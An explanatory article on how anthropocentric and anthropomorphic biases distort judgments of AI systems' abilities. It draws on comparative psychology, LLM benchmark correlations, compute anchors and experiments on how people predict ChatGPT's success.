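# Anthropocentric bias in judging the intelligence and risk of artificial minds

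## Anthropocentric and anthropomorphic error

People judge artificial systems with concepts, tests and expectations based on humans and, to a lesser degree, other animals. As a result, they may credit a machine with a human trait it does not have, or miss an ability or a danger because it does not look like the human kind. Animal behaviour researchers were arguing about both mistakes long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

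A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell anthropocentric from anthropomorphic error. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave a series of analogies to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places on. The models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell then tried a version with a shuffled alphabet, and the models got worse. They concluded that LLMs lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and his colleagues instead attributed the drop to the need to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which LLMs of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. In *Anthropocentric Bias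 in Language Model Evaluation* (2026), Millière and Rathkopf recount the exchange and think that counting could explain the gap. A person who can see the new alphabet hardly notices having to count.

Depending on which side is right, either Lewis and Mitchell wrongly assumed that what is trivial for humans is trivial for the models, or Webb and colleagues read too much into the models' first success.

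### The two errors

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits, motives or abilities to a non-human system without sufficient evidence. Psychologists often use the word more loosely. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), for instance, uses it for the human tendency to attribute human-like qualities, intentions or consciousness to non-humans, whether or not the attribution is well founded. The narrower sense works better for questions of bias, because an attribution supported by evidence is not a mistake.

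Anthropocentric bias is judging a non-human system by human standards without good reason, and so missing real abilities or dangers unlike those of humans. Millière and Rathkopf are concerned with abilities, but the bias can also hide dangers. Someone who watches only for human-style malice will overlook a system that does harm without malice.

The phrase "without good reason" matters because human standards are sometimes the right ones. Humans are the only undisputed example of a creature that thinks with language, and LLMs learn from text that humans wrote, so there is a case for measuring LLMs against humans. In the 2024 version of *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start there, but they argue that a human ability can guide what researchers look for without determining what they must find. They also warn against building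 facts about brains into the definition of an ability, because a silicon machine would then lack the ability by definition, whatever experiments showed.

One person can commit both errors. A lawyer might give a chatbot an old bar exam, see it pass, and conclude that it must understand a client's troubles the way a junior colleague would. When it miscounts the letters in a word the next day, she might conclude that it cannot really reason about anything. The first conclusion is anthropomorphic and the second anthropocentric, but both assume that abilities that occur together in people also occur together in machines. In *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition* (2024), Scotto quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who saw a similar connection in the study of animals and wrote that the two are "never far apart".

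### Performance and competence

Both errors involve inferring what a system can do from what it did. Noam Chomsky gave the standard account of that inference for language in 1965. As Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a speaker's competence is an idealised knowledge of the grammar, and performance is the speaker's actual use of it, including the effects of limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. Someone who gets lost in a long sentence still knows English. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition think the gap between competence and performance is so wide that a record of what people say is a poor guide to what they know. Linguists from other schools think the gap is much narrower.

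This version is awkward to apply to machines. It relies on a notion of knowledge that may apply only to people, and the lapses it excuses are mostly temporary, so an experimenter can remove them by letting the speaker rest or try again. Millière finds no exact equivalent in neural networks. The closest cases he gives are a network that represents a grammatical feature internally but doesn't reflect it in its output, and one in which several circuits (parts that each carry out some computation) compete to control the output.

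Millière and Rathkopf therefore restate the distinction in terms of behaviour. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Performance does not always reflect competence. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, and a competent student can perform badly because of panic.

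The 2024 version defined competence as the capacity to succeed under *ideal* conditions. That definition is too broad, because conditions could be ideal for a system merely because the right answers happen to be words it often produces anyway. The 2026 version rules out this kind of luck by replacing "ideal" with "fair". Under fair conditions, the mechanisms behind the ability can work without obstruction from unrelated factors.

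This definition could let an enthusiast defend any claim of ability by calling every failed test unfair. To prevent this, anyone who calls a test unfair should have to make a prediction that could turn out false. For example, someone who blames counting for the failure on shuffled alphabets must predict that a model with a reliable way to count will do better.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Psychologists know that a test score can overstate or understate a person's ability, but researchers testing LLMs tend to consider only the first possibility. Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating a failed test as proof that an ability is missing when something incidental caused the failure. They use "mechanistic chauvinism" for denying that a success is real because the machine used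 a non-human method. They suspect that both errors grow out of a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphism. They may be right, but their examples do not establish how widespread the uneven treatment is, which would take a survey of the literature.

### How the argument went for animals

Darwin held that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. In the late nineteenth century, George Romanes used this view to justify a method of studying animal minds. According to *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026), he practised "introspection by analogy", imagining what he would do in an animal's situation and inferring from that what the animal's mind was like.

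In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule that became famous in comparative psychology as Morgan's canon. Under this rule, observers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. For example, a dog that lifts the latch of a gate may understand how latches work, or it may have lifted the latch by accident and repeated the movement because the gate opened. Observers should not credit the dog with understanding if the second explanation can account for what it did.

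Scholars have disputed ever since how much the canon forbids. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* traces one misreading, as a general rule in favour of simple explanations, back to 1899. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, criticises another, that the canon rules out every mental explanation of behaviour that a behaviourist could explain some other way. Morgan himself was not that strict. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025) describes him marvelling at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer to pack down the earth over her burrow. The practical difference is between a strong reading, on which the observer accepts the lower explanation by default, and a weak one, on which the observer stays undecided until an experiment distinguishes the lower explanation from the higher.

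Morgan's argument for his canon does not transfer to machines as it stands. According to Clatterbuck and Sober, it rests on two beliefs about evolution: that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. A neural network gets its abilities from training, not evolution, so anyone who wants the canon as a default for LLMs needs another argument for it.

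De Waal thought the canon had done damage. He coined *anthropodenial* for rejecting, before seeing the evidence, traits that humans and animals may share. Scotto cites his example that the recommended scientific term for chimpanzees kissing is "mouth-to-mouth contact". Anthropomorphism produces false positives, in which an observer credits an animal with a trait it lacks. A discipline that guards only against these will accumulate the false negatives that anthropodenial produces.

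Measuring non-humans against an exaggerated picture of human ability can also produce false negatives. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation* in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). His main case is theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others see, want or believe. Both sides in that debate agree that chimpanzees respond appropriately to what a rival can see when they compete, but mostly fail to do so when they are supposed to cooperate. Defenders count the competitive successes as a form of theory of mind. Sceptics such as Penn and Povinelli reserve the term for an ability to reason explicitly about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on this ability "most of the time" in everyday interactions, so chimpanzees are failing a standard that people rarely have to meet. Buckner also notes that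 Povinelli himself has criticised treating the human mind as the gold standard, so evidently people can oppose this bias and still show it.

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. Applied to machines, the rule means examining the human side of a comparison as critically as the machine side. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* finds very little scepticism about how researchers choose and score the human performance. Millière warns that in grammar tests, for example, researchers may demand near-perfect accuracy from a network before they grant it human-like competence, yet dismiss people's mistakes on the same sentences as slips. The inflated standard can also keep rising, and this gradually becomes the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence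 once a machine can do it.

Elliott Sober's response to these errors was that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", a line that Buckner quotes, as do Millière and Rathkopf. Empiricism is appealing because it favours neither error. A rule against anthropomorphism will sometimes lead people away from the truth, whereas a good experiment can come out either way. But Buckner gives a reason to think that empiricism is not quite enough. The theory-of-mind debate grew more heated as results came in, because the two sides had never settled what would count as theory of mind. Evidence protects against bias once people have said which ability they mean and how likely a given result would be with or without it.

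### Telling bias from sound inference

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns that last condition into a test. Write the rule once for "the system has the ability" and once for "it does not", divide the first by the second, and the overall probability of success cancels. What remains is:

odds of ability after a success = odds before × P(success given ability) / P(success given no ability)

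The last term, the chance that a system without the ability would succeed anyway, can legitimately differ between humans and machines. Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, measure fluid intelligence well in people. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that they measure it poorly in machines, because the link between high scores and fluid intelligence holds within the human cognitive architecture.

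Suppose a student and a language model both pass an exam. Before the exam, the examiner thought each had a 0.5 probability of having the ability it tests. Either would pass with probability 0.9 if it had the ability. A student without the ability would almost never pass, but the exam questions may have been in the model's training data, so the model could pass by recall.

| | P(success given ability) | P(success given no ability) | Probability of ability after a pass |
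|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Model, questions it may have seen | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Model, new questions | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The student's odds rise from 1 to 45 and the model's from 1 to 2.25, so the examiner is right to trust the student's pass more. If she writes new questions that the model cannot have seen, the 0.4 falls to 0.02 and the gap should close. She is biased if she still rates the model at 0.69 and can offer no other reason.

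The same calculation can also correct anthropomorphism. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found that simple regressions on the internal activity of LLMs could recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and many readers took this as proof that the models had learned a literal map of the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, asked in effect how likely the result would be without any such learning. They passed noisy coordinates, mixed with irrelevant random features, through a small untrained network, and a regression still recovered rough positions. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it looked, though it is hard to say how much weaker, because their network received the coordinates as input, whereas an LLM receives text. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that the training text very probably contained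 coordinates too, or things closely correlated with them.

The same calculation applies to failures. On the figures above, when a student fails the new exam, the probability that they have the ability drops to about 0.09, because someone with the ability fails only one time in ten. Suppose, again with an invented number, that some quirk of the format makes a competent model fail seven times in ten. After a model fails, the probability that it has the ability is then still about 0.42, and an examiner who lowers it to 0.09 has made the anthropocentric mistake. The letter-string dispute is about how often a model that can reason by analogy would fail the shuffled puzzle because it cannot count.

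An examiner may also have started with a lower opinion of the model, and she may have had good reason to. But if she began at 0.1, one pass on new questions should raise her estimate to 0.83, and a second, independent pass should raise it above 0.99. If her estimate has not moved after the model has passed ten new exams, her starting point cannot explain her doubt.

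## Which facts about animal intelligence hold for machines

An examiner's starting opinion of a machine comes partly from regularities in people and other animals. Someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. People find seeing and walking easy and calculus hard. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, and people are cleverer than both. Intelligence seems to require a large brain. These regularities have biological causes, some better understood than others. They are a reason to expect the same of a trained network only if a similar cause operates there or if measurements of networks show the same pattern.

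### Abilities that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. The average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single statistical factor, which Spearman called *g* for general intelligence, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Other species show something similar. *A Modular Mind* cites experiments on mice in which one factor accounted for 23 to 44% of the variation.

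*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that a century of research has produced no consensus on the cause of *g*. Some psychologists think that people differ in one underlying resource, such as the speed of their neurons. Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that any two tests share some of them. In a third account, abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and then finds reasoning problems easier to follow. Thomson's account and the third both predict that test scores will correlate positively even if there is no general ability inside the head.

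AI models show the same pattern more strongly. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 LLMs, discarded near-copies, and compared the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and one factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Part of the difference from humans comes from test length, because longer tests give steadier scores, which correlate better. On the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The choice of tests was also narrow, with none of spatial ability. But that probably doesn't explain the rest of the difference entirely, since even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human IQ test, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 with each other.

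The share of variation that the general factor explains depends on the sample. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) at 75% across 156 models, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) at 90% across 19 models. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

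Some of the correlation arises because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that mixes the two will show positive correlations whatever the cause. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives this warning about its own correlation figures. Krakauer tried to correct for the effect by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark. The general factor remained, but its share fell from 90% to 77%.

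Krakauer also thinks that models have begun to specialise, but his evidence for this is thinner. On four benchmarks, the first factor's share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 and 64% among later ones. The later group has only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm the change. He also reports that the correlations left after removing the general factor are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But his five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must sum to roughly zero. Five quantities of similar size that sum to zero necessarily have an average correlation of about −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, although the pattern of which benchmarks still correlate positively might be.

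Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why the abilities of AI models rise together. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look almost the same either way, but Epoch AI finds slight support for the contingent explanation in a second, much weaker factor. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this factor because they were good at long tasks on a computer but less good at vision and mathematics, which roughly matched what Anthropic was working on.

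The contingent explanation has no close counterpart in animals, and it limits what anyone can infer from a high score. A model that gets better at programming should also get better at untested tasks if the cause is deep, but if the cause is contingent, we can expect improvement only in abilities that some developer has paid to develop.

### Uneven abilities within one system

We can't tell from any of these correlations whether a given system's abilities are even. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on an essay test and 10, 20 and 30 on a counting test. The two tests correlate perfectly, yet all three models write well and count badly. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member is.

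Real models look similar to the three in the example. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a set of AI systems and found that the systems had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system. Planning actions and tracking hidden objects were among the weakest.

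People call such a profile "jagged". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models in ten areas taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but none for storing new long-term memories, for a total of 57 out of 100. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting the areas equally treats the inability to store memories as a loss of ten points, when it may undermine everything else. Performance can also vary between tasks that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on other, similar-looking ones.

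One proposed cause is the way networks learn. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited amount of adjustment to a network. Adjustment that improves one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities share structure. The argument is a mathematical model, not a measurement, but it fits a difference between children and networks. Almost every child has to learn to walk, recognise faces, talk and remember yesterday, while a network has to learn only what lowers its training error.

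Still, people look even partly because people made the ruler. An IQ test compares each score with other people's, so an average person gets a flat profile by construction. On a scale that gave equal weight to recognising faces and multiplying ten-digit numbers in the head, everyone would look jagged. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to avoid this by measuring generality without reference to a population. They plot an agent's success rate, ψ, against the difficulty of the problems, *h*, and define capability as the area under the curve:

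Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Generality is high when the curve stays near the top up to some difficulty and then drops sharply. An agent that solves every easy problem and no hard ones counts as general but not very capable. One that solves some problems at every level is less general, even if its average score is the same. On a set of letter-series puzzles, one person scored as more general but less capable than a machine. On another set of tasks, simple learning programs scored as more general than people.

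The measure still needs a scale of difficulty. If researchers base it on how often people fail, a machine that finds different things hard will look less general than it would on a scale based on, say, how much memory a problem needs. Some of the jaggedness therefore comes from the choice of scale. Whatever the scale, an employer who sees a model do advanced mathematics still has to check whether it can count, which she could safely assume of a person.

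### What is easy for people

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers were already good at mathematics, chess and IQ tests but could not match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes him alongside the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 1994 that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

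Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities until they take no conscious effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people do it slowly and with conscious effort. How easy a task feels therefore depends on how well evolution has prepared people for it, and is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

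If that is right, how easy a task is for humans doesn't predict how easy it is for machines. It doesn't follow that tasks easy for humans are hard for machines and vice versa, as the popular version of the paradox claims. A network has no evolutionary past of its own, and which tasks are easy for it depends mostly on the examples and feedback available in training. Object recognition is among the most ancient skills, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image classifiers took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. They had a huge collection of labelled photographs to learn from.

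Robots have nothing comparable for movement. Béchard writes in Scientific American that most humanoid robots still learn from human operators who steer them remotely, or in simulators. According to Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg blames perception, control and physics; cameras, for example, are less reliable than eyes. Robotics has also had less money and fewer people than the rest of AI, so some of the gap may reflect less effort rather than greater difficulty.

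The gap remained in 2026. A reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' leading humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved. Videos can give a different impression. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still go wrong in ordinary use.

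Stairs and doors are striking examples, but they don't establish a general law. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* says that people repeat the paradox as fact although nobody has tested it. Testing it would require a sample of tasks that weren't chosen for being surprising. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but people rarely cite such cases. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks are selected in a similar way, because those on which the best models do badly attract attention. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that what people find easy is an unreliable guide to what is easy for machines.

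### One ladder for all minds

Aristotle ranked living things by their degree of perfection. Medieval writers turned this ranking into a chain that ran from minerals through plants and animals to humans, angels and God. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes a related diagram, the Tree of Porphyry, which European schools used to teach logic from the third century to the nineteenth. The tree set humans apart as the rational animal.

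Evolution does not arrange species on a ladder. Living species are the tips of a branching tree, and none is an earlier version of another. Pigeons can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away, which most people could not do without a map, but nobody ranks pigeons above people because of it. The ladder seems plausible because animals with larger brains tend to solve a wider range of problems in the laboratory, and people solve the widest range.

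Machines are even harder to rank on the ladder of intelligence than pigeons are. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Ray Kurzweil's account of "narrow AI", which performs a specific function at the human level or better. People rank such systems below humans because each does only one thing or a few. The ladder therefore mixes how well a system does something with how many things it can do, and a chess program's rank depends on which of these counts.

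An attempt to build the ladder from data had the same problem. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to a scale that ranks AI models by their benchmark scores. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average person ranked above the domain experts, because average people had mostly taken tests that are trivial for humans and hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The expected order appeared only after the lab removed eight of the benchmarks that are easy for humans. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to compare technical knowledge, but the resulting ladder applies only to that.

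The lab's later *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four. At the end of August 2026, the best AI models were above every human group on science questions. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These placings are tentative because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have data, and the lab had to build in the assumption that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. In four of the statistical model's ten runs, the AI models were still below the average person on the puzzles. The science scale may also measure breadth of recall more than scientific skill, since people with doctorates in chemistry got only 43% on one of its chemistry tests.

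In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky kept the idea of a single scale of intelligence but changed its proportions. He wrote that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He drew a longer one, with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the low end. A reader who accepts this scale may conclude that AI, after taking so long to reach the village idiot, will soon pass Einstein.

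AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, disputes both steps. It argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, and it has also collected histories of particular tasks.

| Task | Stretch of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
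| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| Technical and scientific benchmarks | Average person to domain expert | About 2.5 years |

The chess and Go figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the StarCraft figure also comes from AI Impacts. The last row uses the Policy Lab's dates, December 2022 and May 2025, so it leaves out the human-easy tests. The lab projects that models will reach the level of the very best human performers around October 2027, which would make the whole crossing take about five years.

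The board games are strong evidence against the idea that machines must pass quickly through the human range. Defenders of Yudkowsky's drawing can reply that it was about general minds, and that a chess program is not one. LLMs are closer to what he meant, and they have improved much faster than chess programs did, though not overnight. The number of years also depends on how much effort people put in, not only on how much the machines had to improve, and investment in AI during the 2020s was far greater than anything chess programmers had.

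Both sides could be partly right. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses an explanation from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. She accepts that human brains are nearly identical in design compared with other possible brains. But people carry different loads of slightly harmful mutations, and copies of one machine can perform very differently if some have faulty parts. Human performance could then vary widely despite the similar design, and an engineer whose machine reaches the low end of the human range would have no reason to expect it to cover the rest within months.

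The distance between Einstein and the village idiot also depends on the task used to measure it. A commenter in *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* points out that the gap between individuals looks much larger in writing fiction or programming than in finding a way through a maze, which other animals can also do.

### How much computation a mind needs

The rough counterpart of brain size in a network is its number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* notes that people's scores on tests of general intelligence correlate with brain volume. Among LLMs, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, with the steepest gains below about ten billion parameters. But the first correlation compares people with people, and the second compares LLMs with LLMs. Using the brain to estimate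 how large a machine has to be also requires a conversion between brain size and parameter count.

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. One of his methods starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He checked this range against other methods, including one based on the brain's energy use, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

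The condition about software matters a great deal. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is roughly the computing power of a brain, but the chip can do nothing until someone has trained a network to run on it.

In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation that training would take. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.) An anchor is a biological quantity that might indicate this amount. Her lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, this is 10²⁴ FLOP before any adjustment. Her evolution anchor is the computation of all animal nervous systems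 since neurons first appeared, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which start from a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain and extrapolate from machine learning how much training it would need. She assumed that better algorithms would keep lowering the requirement. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

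Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a very poor guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict human-level AI from the date when computers use 20 watts. He added that in 1988 Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI around 2010.

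Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. Cotra's model also left room for the differences Yudkowsky had in mind, since it spreads probability over many orders of magnitude and allows for improvements in algorithms. This is a fair defence against the charge of false precision, but it is also a large concession, because a range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ is compatible with almost any forecast, and evidence about machine learning, rather than about brains, is needed to narrow it.

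Training runs have since passed the lower anchor. OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that training the model took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For later models, the most widely used outside estimates are Epoch AI's.

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Lifetime anchor, unadjusted | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025), estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

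On these figures, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a human upbringing, and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Neither could do everything a thirty-year-old can, so an upbringing's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. But this conclusion depends on Carlsmith's central estimate. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the figure for an upbringing rises to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 used and about a fifth of what Grok 4 used.

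The comparison does not show that brains learn by some method machines cannot match. The lifetime anchor leaves out evolution's part in shaping the child's brain, whereas a network starts with random numbers. The two also use their computation on very different material. A thirteen-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

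The evolution anchor is harder to test, because Grok 4's training compute is still more than fourteen orders of magnitude below it. Models have used a tiny fraction of that compute to acquire many abilities that animals lack, so at least those abilities did not require rerunning evolution. But models learned them largely from text written by people, who are themselves a product of evolution. The biological figures are not enough to determine whether the abilities models still lack will also take so little compute.

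## Predicting a machine's abilities from what people find hard

Someone deciding whether to give a task to an AI system has usually seen it do only a few other things. People also have to judge each other from a few examples, and a good rule is to consider how hard each task is. A job applicant who can't add two fractions is probably weak at mathematics in general, whereas one who gets a difficult integral wrong may still be good at it. Solving the integral is also better evidence of mathematical ability than adding the fractions.

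The rule follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an examiner thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows how often each kind of candidate solves an easy and a hard problem. With invented numbers:

| Problem | Strong candidate solves it | Weak candidate solves it | Probability of "strong" after a success | Probability of "strong" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
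| Hard | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Failing an easy problem lowers an examiner's estimate of a candidate's ability the most, and solving a hard one raises it the most. But the examiner has to know which problems are easy for the candidate. Human projection is the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for a machine. An examiner who projects will judge a machine by the same rule as a person, even if the machine fails "easy" problems as often as "hard" ones.

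Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, express the degree of projection as a number λ between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

In their derivation, the observer starts from human difficulty and adjusts it as far as her information about the machine allows. The less she knows about the machine, the closer λ is to 1.

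### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%. But it failed about one in five of the problems people found easy, and about the same share of those they found hard.

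They then paid 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants first tried each problem themselves. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed with difficulty, but participants' estimates of it fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

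Every ten-point rise in a problem's difficulty for people lowered participants' estimates by about three points for ChatGPT and nearly seven for a person. Participants seem to have applied human difficulty to ChatGPT about half as strongly as to a person, but some of the gap probably comes from a belief that machines are better at mathematics, since a better solver's performance drops less as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about people, estimates for a person fell with difficulty almost as slowly as estimates for ChatGPT.

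Participants also revised their estimates as the rule predicts. Each gave an estimate for one hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and estimated again. A success raised the estimate more if the other problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more if the other problem was easy. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

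ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, so its scores are only of historical interest. A model that solved nearly all 414 problems would also have a flat success rate, but one close to 100%, and people with the same expectations would underestimate it on almost every problem. People's expectations may also have changed since 2023.

### All or nothing

If a single level of ability determined how well an agent did every task, an AI that beat people at one task would beat them at all of them. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that projects fully can never settle on using AI for some tasks and people for the rest. Once it sees the AI do better than people on one kind of task, it concludes that the AI is better at the other kind too. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it altogether.

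They tested a version of this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time choosing a person or the AI and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then chose a final policy for ten problems of each kind. Fifty-nine participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw it presented as a "black box".

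| | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Used the AI only for hard problems | 55% | 73% |

A human-like presentation more than doubled the share of participants who overused the AI. But more than half of the "Morgan" group still chose the best policy. Under the theory, full projectors never do this, so most participants can't have been projecting fully.

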